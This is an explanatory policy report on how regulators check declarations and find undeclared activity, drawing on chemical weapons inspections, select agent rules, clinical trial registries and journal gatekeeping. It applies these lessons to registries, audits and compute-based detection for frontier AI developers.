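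*Oversight of the Select Agent Program*, by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), explains that registered laboratories must also inspect themselves every year. In an earlier review, the same office found that the CDC had generally met its own inspection goals but could strengthen its oversight.

The FBI runs background checks on individuals. In 2024, 8,902 people held a current approval, an average of 39 per entity, and FSAP denied access to 18. An approval lasts at most three years, so if a third come up for renewal each year, the government handles roughly 3,000 checks a year and refuses about 0.6 per cent. The checks can be useful even with so few refusals, because people with a disqualifying record have little reason to apply.

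A background check can only find what is already on record. Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, still had access to anthrax in 2007, four years after the checks began. The FBI eventually concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, but he died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

### Reading clinical trial entries

The National Library of Medicine has no inspectors like these. When a sponsor submits an entry to ClinicalTrials.gov, software checks for missing fields and a staff member then reads it for errors and contradictions. If the sponsor reports that 60 people took part but gives blood pressure results for 70, the reviewer sends the entry back. Under the 2016 regulation, the sponsor then has 15 days to correct or explain a registration entry and 25 days for results.

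Reviewing registry entries catches a good deal of carelessness. But reviewers have no patient files to compare with the entry, so an invented trial with consistent numbers would probably pass. FDA inspectors visit hospitals and sponsors, mainly to check how participants are treated and to verify the data behind new drug applications. They could compare registry entries with the files during these visits, but most registered trials never receive one.

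Publishing declarations lets outsiders check them. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of an entry, so anyone can see whether a sponsor changed the main outcome partway through a trial. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had planned to measure, and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the journal. The OPCW treats most industrial declarations as confidential, so outside chemists cannot check those.

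### The chance of finding a violator

An authority that visits only a fraction of its sites can calculate how likely it is to reach at least one violator. If there are N declared sites, d of them are in violation, and inspectors choose n sites at random, the chance is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction is the number of possible lists of sites to visit, and the top is the number of those lists that include no violators.

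If two of 10 sites are violators and inspectors visit three at random, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible selections. Eight sites are compliant, so C(8, 3) = 56 selections contain no violator. The chance of visiting at least one violator is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

If 10 of the 4,441 sites with unlisted organic chemicals were violators, 137 random visits a year would have a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. The OPCW would have to make about 1,150 visits a year, more than eight times as many, to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If 10 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites were violators, 42 random visits would have an 87 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

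These are the chances that inspectors reach at least one violator. The manager of a particular site that breaks the rules faces only the 3.1 per cent annual chance of inspection shown in the table, whatever other sites do. Over ten years of independent draws, the chance of at least one inspection is about 27 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation at the sites they visit. If they noticed only half, the 27 per cent chance of catching at least one of 10 violators in a year would fall to about 14 per cent. Choosing sites by risk improves the odds if the risk model is accurate, but the model relies on the declarations, and a competent cheat would presumably file one that suggests low risk.

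### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, shows how much inspectors can miss at a registered laboratory. Dugway grew anthrax spores, treated them with gamma radiation meant to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories to test detectors and develop diagnostic methods. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these supposedly dead samples and told the CDC.

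The Defense Department then tested Dugway's remaining stock and found live spores in about half the batches. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Nobody fell ill, although doctors gave precautionary antibiotics to some people who had handled the samples.

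Dugway had declared its anthrax to FSAP, which had inspected it during those years. But dead spores are not a select agent, so once Dugway's staff had classified a batch as dead, they could ship it to an unregistered laboratory without the approval that a live shipment needs. An honest mistake in one test therefore took live spores out of the regulated system, and an inspector who read the paperwork would have found it in order.

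The test could miss live spores because it covered only a small part of each batch. After irradiation, staff put that part in a growth medium and waited to see if anything grew. If ten live spores survive in a vial and a technician tests a twentieth of the contents, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The Defense Department's July 2015 review found no single cause, but it found that scientists lacked thoroughly validated methods both for killing the spores and for checking that they were dead.

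More frequent inspections would probably not have helped much, because inspectors were not trying to grow spores from the supposedly dead batches. Since 2017 FSAP has required laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and keep a certificate for each batch. Inspectors can check the certificate, which is an improvement, but the laboratory still writes it.

### Sites that are not on the list

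The N in the sampling formula covers only declared sites. If six of 10 violating sites have never filed a declaration, d is four, and the OPCW's chance of inspecting a violator among the sites that make unlisted organic chemicals falls from 27 per cent to 12 per cent. The six undeclared sites would not get a routine inspection even if the OPCW inspected all 5,072 declared sites every year.

Even many clean inspections of declared sites are poor evidence that a country is hiding nothing. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria declared, yet could never confirm that Syria had declared everything. A challenge inspection can reach an undeclared site, but a member state has to request it.

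Routine inspections help a little in checking that declarations are complete. Inspectors may come across an undeclared plant next to the declared one, or find a customer in the declared site's sales ledger who should have filed a declaration but hasn't. But both depend on the undeclared activity having some connection to a declared site, and a government that builds a secret factory can take care to avoid any such connection.

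### Outside checks on AI developers

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers to check an AI developer's filings. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce requests for documents from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the EU AI Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

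These powers, in Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, concern documents and models. Article 92 does not mention entering a company's offices or data centres. It also does not set up regular evaluations like the OPCW's yearly draw, so a provider with convincing documents and no public scandal may never be evaluated.

An evaluator with enough access could do something like a mass balance on computing time. Suppose a provider declares that it trained a model with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to its logs, 20,000 chips ran for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Multiplying these gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves 1.4 × 10^25 unexplained. Failed runs and small experiments could account for the difference, but so could a second model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Neither the EU nor the American states require developers to file such logs routinely, so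 an evaluator would have to ask for them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits by private auditors from 2028. This makes outside scrutiny routine, which the EU's law does not, but the developer hires the auditor. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, do not need repeat business from the factories they inspect.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to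 pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. Smokestack pollution is easier to measure than AI safety practices, so auditors of AI developers may have even more room to please their clients. Illinois could adopt random assignment or repeat checks before 2028, though it would first need to find enough qualified auditors.

Some companies have promised to go further voluntarily. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly the access an employee has to internal systems, staff and documents. The paper recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They would start by assessing how the company monitors its internal AI agents,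 the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

An embedded evaluator could notice things that no visiting inspector would, such as a large training run that does not appear in any filing. This would partly check whether filings are complete as well as correct. But a company that hosts an evaluator voluntarily can narrow or end the access, perhaps just when the findings become embarrassing, and a company that never invites one gets no scrutiny.

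California has a similar shortage of people to do the checking. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

New York's new office, DIGIT, appears to have no express power to inspect. The RAISE Act's registration section does not provide for visits to a developer or tests of its models. DIGIT can require a developer to supply further information with its disclosure statement, but the answers would come from the same company that wrote the statement. The state's attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, but someone first has to suspect a violation. DIGIT could check filings against outside information, such as a company's public announcements or what it has told the European Commission.

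## Matching records to find those who did not file

Officials can look for undeclared activity without site visits if they have a second record of the same activity. If a supplier reports selling a regulated chemical to a factory that has filed nothing, officials have the factory's name and a reason to contact it. The best second records are those others keep for their own purposes, such as billing, because the factory cannot easily avoid appearing in them.

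### Exporters and importers of chemicals

Every year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they exported to and imported from every other country. OPCW staff compare the exporter's figure with the importer's and record a "transfer discrepancy" if the two differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical, which is 1 tonne for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for anything in Schedule 3.

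Suppose one country declares that it exported 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a neighbour, and the neighbour declares no imports. The OPCW writes to both governments. The neighbour's officials may then discover an importer they did not know about, which supplies an ink factory they should have declared.

Most of the comparisons turn up discrepancies. For trade in 2023, the OPCW found them in 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold. The rate has been about this high for years, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) and OPCW (2023).

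| Year of trade | Transfers above threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2021 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Most of the causes of discrepancies listed in the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are mundane. Officials mistype a number or enter kilograms as tonnes. Some countries use the comma as a decimal point, so "1,500 tonnes" can mean one and a half tonnes or fifteen hundred. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the two governments declare the same cargo in different years, which creates a discrepancy in both years. An exporter may also name as the destination a country that the goods only passed through. Economists who compare ordinary customs records have the same difficulty, and the National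 Academies' *Innovation, Global Value Chains, and Globalization Measurement* (2022) cites an estimate that 80 per cent of trade is indirect.

Differences in national rules also cause discrepancies. Suppose three companies export 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical with a one-tonne declaration threshold to the same foreign buyer. If their government requires reports only from companies that export more than one tonne, it will declare 1.2 tonnes, while the buyer's government declares 2.6. The treaty requires national totals, so the exporting government has declared too little, even though all three companies obeyed national law.

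The guidance lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of discrepancies but gives no percentages. Rounding probably accounts for few of them, because the OPCW counts only differences above the threshold. Concealment can hardly account for most of them either, since the discrepancies in 2023 involved nearly half of the treaty's members. But a secret purchase would look just like a typing error, and OPCW staff would have to pick it out from more than 500 other cases. A government can also reply that it has checked its figures and found nothing wrong, which leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

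The OPCW has tried to reduce discrepancies by getting scheduled chemicals their own customs codes. Customs officers classify goods by six-digit codes, and many scheduled chemicals used to share a code with other products. The OPCW worked with the World Customs Organization to give the 33 most traded ones their own codes from January 2017, and proposed another 15 for 2022. But the discrepancy rate was higher in 2019, 2021 and 2023 than in 2017. Late filing also makes matching harder, and 26 of the 102 states that declared their past activities missed the deadline in 2024.

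Matching works much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. States generally have to notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer 30 days in advance, and both governments notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. There are few such transfers, and officials presumably take more care with nerve agents than with industrial chemicals. Having both governments report the same shipment, instead of separately adding up a year's trade, must also help. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) likewise approves transfers one at a time.

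Even perfect trade data would leave gaps. A country could import 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from each of five suppliers and declare none of it, and the OPCW's comparison would flag nothing, because no single difference exceeds 30 tonnes. Trade data also don't cover chemicals that a country makes and uses at home.

### The West Fertilizer explosion

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supply business in West, Texas. About 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser detonated, damaging schools, homes and a nursing home, according to *Chemical Safety* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, counted 15 deaths, including 12 emergency responders.

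Since 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) had required any plant with more than a set amount of certain chemicals to fill in an online questionnaire, the Top-Screen. The department used the answers to decide which plants terrorists were most likely to attack or steal from, and those plants had to prepare security plans. The threshold for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate was one ton. West Fertilizer had told the Texas health department that it stored up to 270 tons, but it had never filed a Top-Screen.

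The company had also filed a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for 54,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, another fertiliser. CFATS covered anhydrous ammonia above 10,000 pounds, so Homeland Security could have found West Fertilizer by comparing the EPA's list with its own. This would not have required anyone in the federal government to know about the ammonium nitrate, which the EPA's rule did not cover.

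A Top-Screen might not have prevented the explosion. CFATS dealt with theft and terrorism, not fire safety, and West Fertilizer might not have ranked as high-risk. The Chemical Safety Board did not determine the cause of the fire. In 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that someone had started it deliberately, but the finding remains disputed.

President Obama's August 2013 executive order on chemical safety created a working group of Homeland Security, the EPA and four other departments to improve how they shared information (Anderson 2019, testimony for the GAO). Homeland Security compared its Top-Screen records with the EPA's list and with state data, then wrote to plants that were missing from its own records.

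Those plants had not necessarily broken the rule. Some had sold their stock or held less than the CFATS threshold. Public water systems were exempt, and since 2008 the department had let farmers who used the chemicals on their own land put off filing indefinitely. A plant might also have filed under its parent company's name. It is unclear how many of the plants that received letters had broken the rule. There was also no reliable national total to compare with. The GAO found at least 1,345 sites with ammonium nitrate in Homeland Security's data from August 2013, but could not determine how many the country had because each agency used different thresholds and exemptions. The Associated Press, in an investigation reported by PBS, similarly blamed poor information sharing for the number of unknown sites.

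Many of the plants that did file reported inaccurate information. CFATS required plants that held toxic chemicals to calculate how far a dangerous cloud could spread. In 2015 the GAO estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such plants, or 44 per cent, had misreported the distance. Homeland Security checked the figure only for plants it already classified as high-risk for a toxic release, so a plant that understated the distance could escape both the classification and the check. By 2018 the department had begun reviewing what plants reported, according to the GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018).

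Congress then let the programme lapse. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend CFATS, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the legal authority expired on 28 July. Homeland Security could no longer require Top-Screens, inspect the roughly 3,200 high-risk plants or check their staff against the terrorist watch list, though it still offered voluntary advice. Two years later Congress had not restored the programme. Officials could still compare the old CFATS files with the EPA's list, but a plant missing from the files would no longer be breaking a rule by not filing.

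### Ethics approvals and unregistered trials

An ethics committee normally has to approve a study before researchers can test a treatment on patients. The committee keeps a file on the trial whether or not anyone registers it, so these files are a good second list to check the registries against. Several research teams have taken every trial that certain committees approved in a given period, searched the public registries for each one and counted those that were missing.

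An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2017) did this for 113 trials that the ethics committee for the Helsinki region of Finland approved in 2007. Researchers had registered 69 of them (61 per cent) before the trial began, and the other 44 late or not at all.

Benjamin Speich and colleagues (2022) looked at 326 randomised trials that committees in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Canada approved in 2012. They searched several registries and the wider internet, and found no registration for about 6 per cent. This figure differs from Chan's partly because Chan's team counted late registration as a failure and Speich's team left out phase 1 and pilot studies. But registration had also had five more years to become routine.

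An approved trial may be legitimately missing from the registries because it never enrolled anyone or because it is a phase 1 trial that the law exempts. Researchers who skip ethics review will not appear in the committee's files either, though skipping review must be rare in hospitals that require approval before a study starts.

The main obstacle to doing this routinely is getting the records. The United States has more than 2,000 ethics committees, most of them attached to a hospital, university or company, and no central list of the trials they approve. The FDA has a partial list, because a company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people generally has to apply to the agency first. A hospital like the one in Ohio, which gives an approved antidepressant to migraine patients, often would not have to apply, so the FDA might never hear of the trial.

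Britain has a single national system for ethics review, which makes matching records much easier. Since January 2022, its Health Research Authority has also sent the details of newly approved drug trials directly to a public registry. Where this is possible, it is better than matching, because researchers no longer have to remember to register.

### Estimating how many are on neither list

Officials can also use two lists to estimate how many people or sites appear on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share have marks. The estimate is

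N ≈ n1 × n2 / m,

where n1 and n2 are the numbers on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the total.

Suppose 60 laboratories have registered with the government, a supplier's records list 50 laboratories that bought regulated material, and 30 are on both lists. Then 30 of the supplier's 50 customers, or 60 per cent, are registered. If those customers are typical, the 60 registered laboratories are also about 60 per cent of all laboratories, so the total is about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 different laboratories, so about 20 are on neither.

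This method only works if being on one list makes a laboratory no more or less likely to be on the other. Laboratories with something to hide will try to stay off both. Suppose that, besides the 100 laboratories in the example, there are 50 evasive ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of appearing on either list. On average they add five names to each list and 0.5 to the overlap. The estimate becomes 65 × 55 / 30.5, or about 117, when the true number is 150. If the evasive laboratories avoid both lists completely, the estimate is 100 again and misses all 50 of them.

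Poor matching has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If misspelled names cause officials to miss six of the 30 matches in the first example, they will calculate 60 × 50 / 24 = 125 laboratories instead of 100 and search for 25 that do not exist. If the data are clean but some laboratories deliberately avoid the lists, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. A third list would let statisticians test whether the other two are related and partly correct for any relationship, but it would not help with laboratories that avoid all three.

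### Records that could reveal an undeclared AI developer

An AI registry will probably have too few entries for such estimates to be reliable. If eight developers register, six appear in another record and four appear in both, the formula gives a total of 12. If only three appear in both, it gives 16. Officials would do better to telephone the two or three companies that appear only in the other record.

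The easiest comparison will be between New York's register and Illinois's, since both laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. But the two lists will be far from independent, because the same lawyers will decide whether a company files in each state, and a company that stays just below the compute threshold will file in neither. Tax authorities already know which companies have revenue above $500 million, though a tax return does not show whether a company trains frontier models.

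Cloud companies have better evidence because their billing records show which customers rented chips, how many and for how long. A customer that rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, as in the earlier example of a training run, would be hard to miss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of these records as possible now. Researchers have also built software that recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their activity. Customers can also split the work among several cloud companies, and a developer that trains a model in its own data centre won't appear in cloud companies' records.

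Neither the EU nor the American states with AI laws routinely collect cloud customer records. In January 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later.

That order also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 chips if each can do about 10^15 a second at its peak. The owner of the 20,000-chip cluster would not have had to report it, although the cluster could train a model well above the EU's threshold.

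Records of chip sales could also serve as the second list, since few companies make or resell the most advanced chips. The US government collects customs filings and licence applications for advanced chips that leave the country, but it has no routine record of sales inside the United States, where many of the largest developers are. Export records may also go out of date once a buyer resells the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry that would follow each chip from the factory to its user. No government runs such a registry, and its proposed purpose is to make a pause in AI development enforceable, which is much more ambitious than finding companies that forgot to file.

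Governments collect some records of power use. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database every year. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers who want 75 megawatts or more to disclose information about their plans when they apply to connect to the grid. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 20,000-chip cluster would need 28 megawatts, which is far above the European threshold but less than half the Texas one.

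Power records can help officials find a large data centre but not determine what it is used for. Ansari notes that weather simulations and financial modelling can also use a lot of electricity for long periods, and that no published study has measured how often a power-based test would mistake them for AI training. In a rented data centre, the electricity contract may also be in the landlord's name. The European Commission could therefore know that a building drew 28 megawatts for three months and still have to ask the operator who had been using the chips.

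## Journals, suppliers and funders that refuse the unregistered

Officials who compare lists must still track down everyone who did not file. A gatekeeper, a third party such as a journal or supplier that refuses to deal with anyone unregistered, gives those people a reason to come forward. A researcher who wants to publish has to register the trial first, so the state does not need to know about it beforehand. Gatekeeping works better when people want what the gatekeeper offers and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

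### The medical journals' rule

In September 2004, a month after GlaxoSmithKline settled the paroxetine case, the editors of 11 medical journals announced that they would stop considering unregistered trials. The journals, which included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) required any trial that started enrolling after 1 July 2005 to be in a public registry by the time the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register, which was in effect an amnesty.

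The registry had to be free to read, open to everyone and run by a non-profit body that checked entries in some way. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

The rule covers trials that American law does not. The Ohio hospital that tests a talking therapy has no legal duty to register, but its doctors must register the trial to publish in one of these journals. The editors at first exempted phase 1 trials, then included those that began enrolling from July 2008 (Laine, Horton and colleagues, *Clinical trial registration*, 2007).

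The deadline is clever because it falls before the first patient enrols, when the company does not yet know the result. The company has to register to keep the option of publishing a good result, and if the result is bad, the entry is already public. If journals accepted registration at submission, companies could register only their successes, because a company that wants to bury a bad result does not care whether a journal would print it. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current version of the rule, likewise says that registering at submission serves none of the purposes of registration.

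Some companies registered their trials but revealed as little as they could, naming the drug only as "investigational drug". In May 2005 journal editors responded by adopting a list of 20 required items and saying they would treat entries with missing or meaningless fields as inadequate (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*).

### The rush to register

Staff at the National Library of Medicine counted the entries before and after the September deadline and reported a 73 per cent rise in under five months (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*).

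| Entries on ClinicalTrials.gov | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials registered by industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations and people registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |

The 1997 law had been much less effective. Between May and July 2004, the FDA found that drug companies had registered only 66 per cent of the trials the law required them to, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. The journals had no legal power, yet companies also began to register studies the law did not cover. The number of registered commercial studies outside the FDA's application process for new drugs rose from 77 to 1,348.

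There was no control group, and the public was paying attention to hidden trials in the summer of 2005, after Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx over heart risks in September 2004. But weekly registrations spiked around 13 September 2005, which is hard to explain except by the journals' deadline.

Part of the 2005 rise came from researchers registering trials that were already running. The registry gained 9,561 entries in just under 21 weeks, or about 460 a week. Laine and colleagues reported that by April 2007 it was gaining a little more than 200 a week, so this backlog perhaps accounted for half of the 2005 rise. By then the registry had more than 40,000 entries.

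Registry entries improved on the points that journal editors had complained about. In May 2005, the entries for 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials lacked a specific drug name, and by October only one of 184 did. Companies were less consistent about stating the main outcome they planned to measure, which the editors required but the registry did not. Pfizer stated the outcome in 221 of 224 new entries, and Novartis did so in eight of 239.

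### Late trials that journals published anyway

A journal's registration rule works only if its editors check the dates, and many evidently do not. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) examined 486 trials in ten leading American specialty journals, all of which endorsed registration. Researchers had never registered 47 of the trials and had registered 99 others more than 30 days after enrolment began, together 30 per cent of the total. In 67 of the 99 late cases, the researchers could have seen some results for the main outcome before they registered the trial.

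Some journals did not try to enforce the deadline. BioMed Central's journals would consider trials registered late, and *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) found that only 33 of the 108 trials published in its BMC series in 2013 had been registered on time.

*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 improperly registered trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021. Most were registered late, by a median of 193 days. *The BMJ* published one, and other journals published 154. Of the 155 published trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE rules, and only 24 openly acknowledged the problem.

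Authors can keep submitting until a journal accepts their paper, so the penalty for registering late is mostly delay. If four in five journals refuse trials registered late, an author who tries five journals at random has a 1 − 0.8^5 = 67 per cent chance of finding at least one without that rule. In the *BMJ* sample, the median time from first submission to publication was 12 months, though some of that delay would have happened anyway because *The BMJ* rejects most papers.

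Journals need to check registration dates themselves because authors' answers can be unreliable. *The BMJ* added an optional question about whether the trial was registered before it started. Of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 incorrectly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or thought that ethics approval counted. An editor can compare the registration date with the enrolment date in a few minutes. The editor should take the enrolment date from the manuscript, because researchers sometimes change the start date in the registry afterwards.

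Journals that claim to follow the rule seem to publish fewer trials that were registered late. Among 149 published Covid-19 trials, 69 per cent of those in these journals were registered on time, against 26 per cent in other journals, according to *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (2025). More careful researchers may prefer journals that claim to follow the rule, so the rule probably accounts for only part of the gap.

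Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, raised a reasonable objection to refusing late trials at all. The rule exists to get every trial reported, and an editor who rejects an unregistered one helps to keep it unreported. The ICMJE allows rare exceptions if the journal explains them in print, but exceptions can become routine. In one case put to COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, a journal asked authors to register a finished trial if they had not already done so. Refusing may also do less harm than it seems to, because unregistered trials are less trustworthy. In the specialty journals, 89 per cent of them reported favourable findings, compared with 64 per cent of registered ones.

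### Laboratories that may ship only to each other

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) relies much less on the gatekeeper's diligence. Suppose a university in Ohio wants a strain of plague bacteria from a laboratory in Texas. The two laboratories first send the federal government a joint transfer request that names the agent and the people responsible at each end. Officials check that the recipient's registration specifically covers plague, and would turn down a laboratory registered only for ricin. The sender must normally be registered for plague too, with exceptions for hospital laboratories that find it in a patient's sample and for approved imports.

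If officials approve the request, the laboratories have 30 days to complete the transfer, and the approval lapses at once if the facts it was based on change. The recipient must report the delivery within two business days. If the package is more than 48 hours late, or arrives damaged, the recipient must notify the government immediately.

Larry Wayne Harris's invented letterhead would not work under this system, because officials check the recipient against their own records. Suppliers also have more reason to enforce the rule than a journal editor, who gets a paper to publish by overlooking a late registration. A laboratory that ships plague without approval risks losing its own registration and facing criminal charges. A refused buyer cannot get around the refusal by trying other suppliers, as an author can by trying other journals, because the same programme must approve every lawful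 shipment.

But the transfer rule cannot stop anyone who does not need a supplier. Anthrax spores survive for decades in soil, wild rodents carry plague in the western United States, and ricin comes from castor beans. Hospital laboratories often acquire select agents by accident, so FSAP requires them to report what they have identified and generally to transfer or destroy it within seven days. Scientists can also build some viruses from their genetic sequence. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Horsepox is not a select agent, but much the same technique could work for viruses that are.

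### Trade with countries outside the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies the same principle to countries. Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and since April 2000 the same restriction has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals. A German company can therefore sell thiodiglycol to an ink factory in India but not to one in Egypt, which has never joined. Weak mixtures and consumer goods packaged for retail sale are exempt.

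For Schedule 3 chemicals, the treaty requires a certificate instead. The company could sell Egypt triethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics and cement additives that can also be used to make a mustard agent, if the Egyptian government first certified the quantity, the end use and the name and address of each end user. The government would also have to promise that nobody would make weapons with the chemical or resell it to another country. The certificate is a declaration from a government that has not agreed to inspections. The treaty required members to consider stricter measures after five years, but they have not extended the ban to Schedule 3.

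The clearest sign that these restrictions encouraged countries to join comes from the United States. While the Senate was debating the treaty in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The industry lobbied for inspections it might otherwise have fought. The Senate approved the treaty that April, and the United States ratified it four days before it took effect. Senators also had military and diplomatic reasons to vote yes.

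Membership worldwide rose from 87 states when the treaty took effect to about 140 by the end of 2000, eight months after the Schedule 2 ban began. It is hard to know how many joined because of trade. Most governments had already signed the treaty and were waiting for their legislatures to approve it, and many have hardly any chemical industry.

The restrictions have not brought in every country that had military reasons to stay out. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not full members, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Higher solvent prices matter little to a government that wants to keep a chemical weapons option, and such a government may be able to make the chemicals at home.

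### Funders and the British research regulator

Funders can act earlier than journals because they know about a trial before it starts and usually pay for it in instalments. Since January 2017 the US National Institutes of Health has required researchers to register every trial it funds and report the results, including phase 1 trials and trials of talking therapies, which the 2007 law does not cover. It can suspend a grant if the researchers do not comply. The 2007 law also requires federal agencies to check that grant holders have made the required filings before releasing the rest of their money. Even so, researchers have been much worse at reporting results than at registering trials.

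The *BMJ* sample gives some idea of how much funding matters. Among trials with non-profit funding, 119 were not properly registered and 152 were, so the odds of a failure were 119/152, or 0.78. Among trials that had no funding or did not mention any, 45 were not properly registered and 11 were, which gives odds of 4.1. The ratio is about 0.19, and Blanco and colleagues obtained 0.20 after adjusting for other differences such as the size of the trial. (The percentages themselves mean little, because the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of properly and improperly registered trials.)

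Grant conditions may not have caused the difference, because funded trials also tend to have paid staff who know the rules. Either way, funders cannot put pressure on the trials most likely to go unregistered.

Britain has gone further and largely removed the need for researchers to register drug trials themselves. A company or university that wants to run a trial there submits one application to both the medicines regulator and an ethics committee. The Health Research Authority then registers the trial using details from the approved application, unless the sponsor has registered it elsewhere or has permission to delay. This mainly helps busy or forgetful researchers, who probably account for much late registration. *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2020) lists lack of awareness and simple oversight among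 the reasons researchers gave.

Officials can register a project automatically only if they can copy its details from an earlier application for approval. A British surgeon comparing two operations goes through ethics review but not the combined process for drug trials, so the surgeon must register the trial personally as a condition of the ethics approval. AI developers in New York and Illinois do not need approval before they train a model, so officials there have no application to copy.

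### A rule that businesses may use only registered models

McKernon and colleagues want to enforce an AI registry mainly through developers' customers. A company that uses a frontier model in its business would have to check that the model is registered or face a fine, which for a large company would depend on its turnover. The government would publish a searchable list with a unique number for each model, and developers could display a certificate or logo. The duty on customers might begin six to 12 months after the registry opened, to give them time to learn about it. Fines on developers would be a secondary means of enforcement.

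The rule's main attraction is that the government would need few investigators. A bank that spends millions of dollars on AI services has lawyers who read its contracts and would insist on proof of registration. The rule could also influence a foreign developer with no office in the country, because its customers there would be subject to the law.

The EU AI Act already requires some users to refuse unregistered AI systems. Public authorities may not use certain "high-risk" systems, such as some used in policing or welfare decisions, if they find that the system is missing from the EU's database. The rule applies only to public bodies and particular uses of AI, so it would not stop a bank from using an undeclared frontier model. In New York, customers will be able to consult the published list of developers, but the RAISE Act does not require them to.

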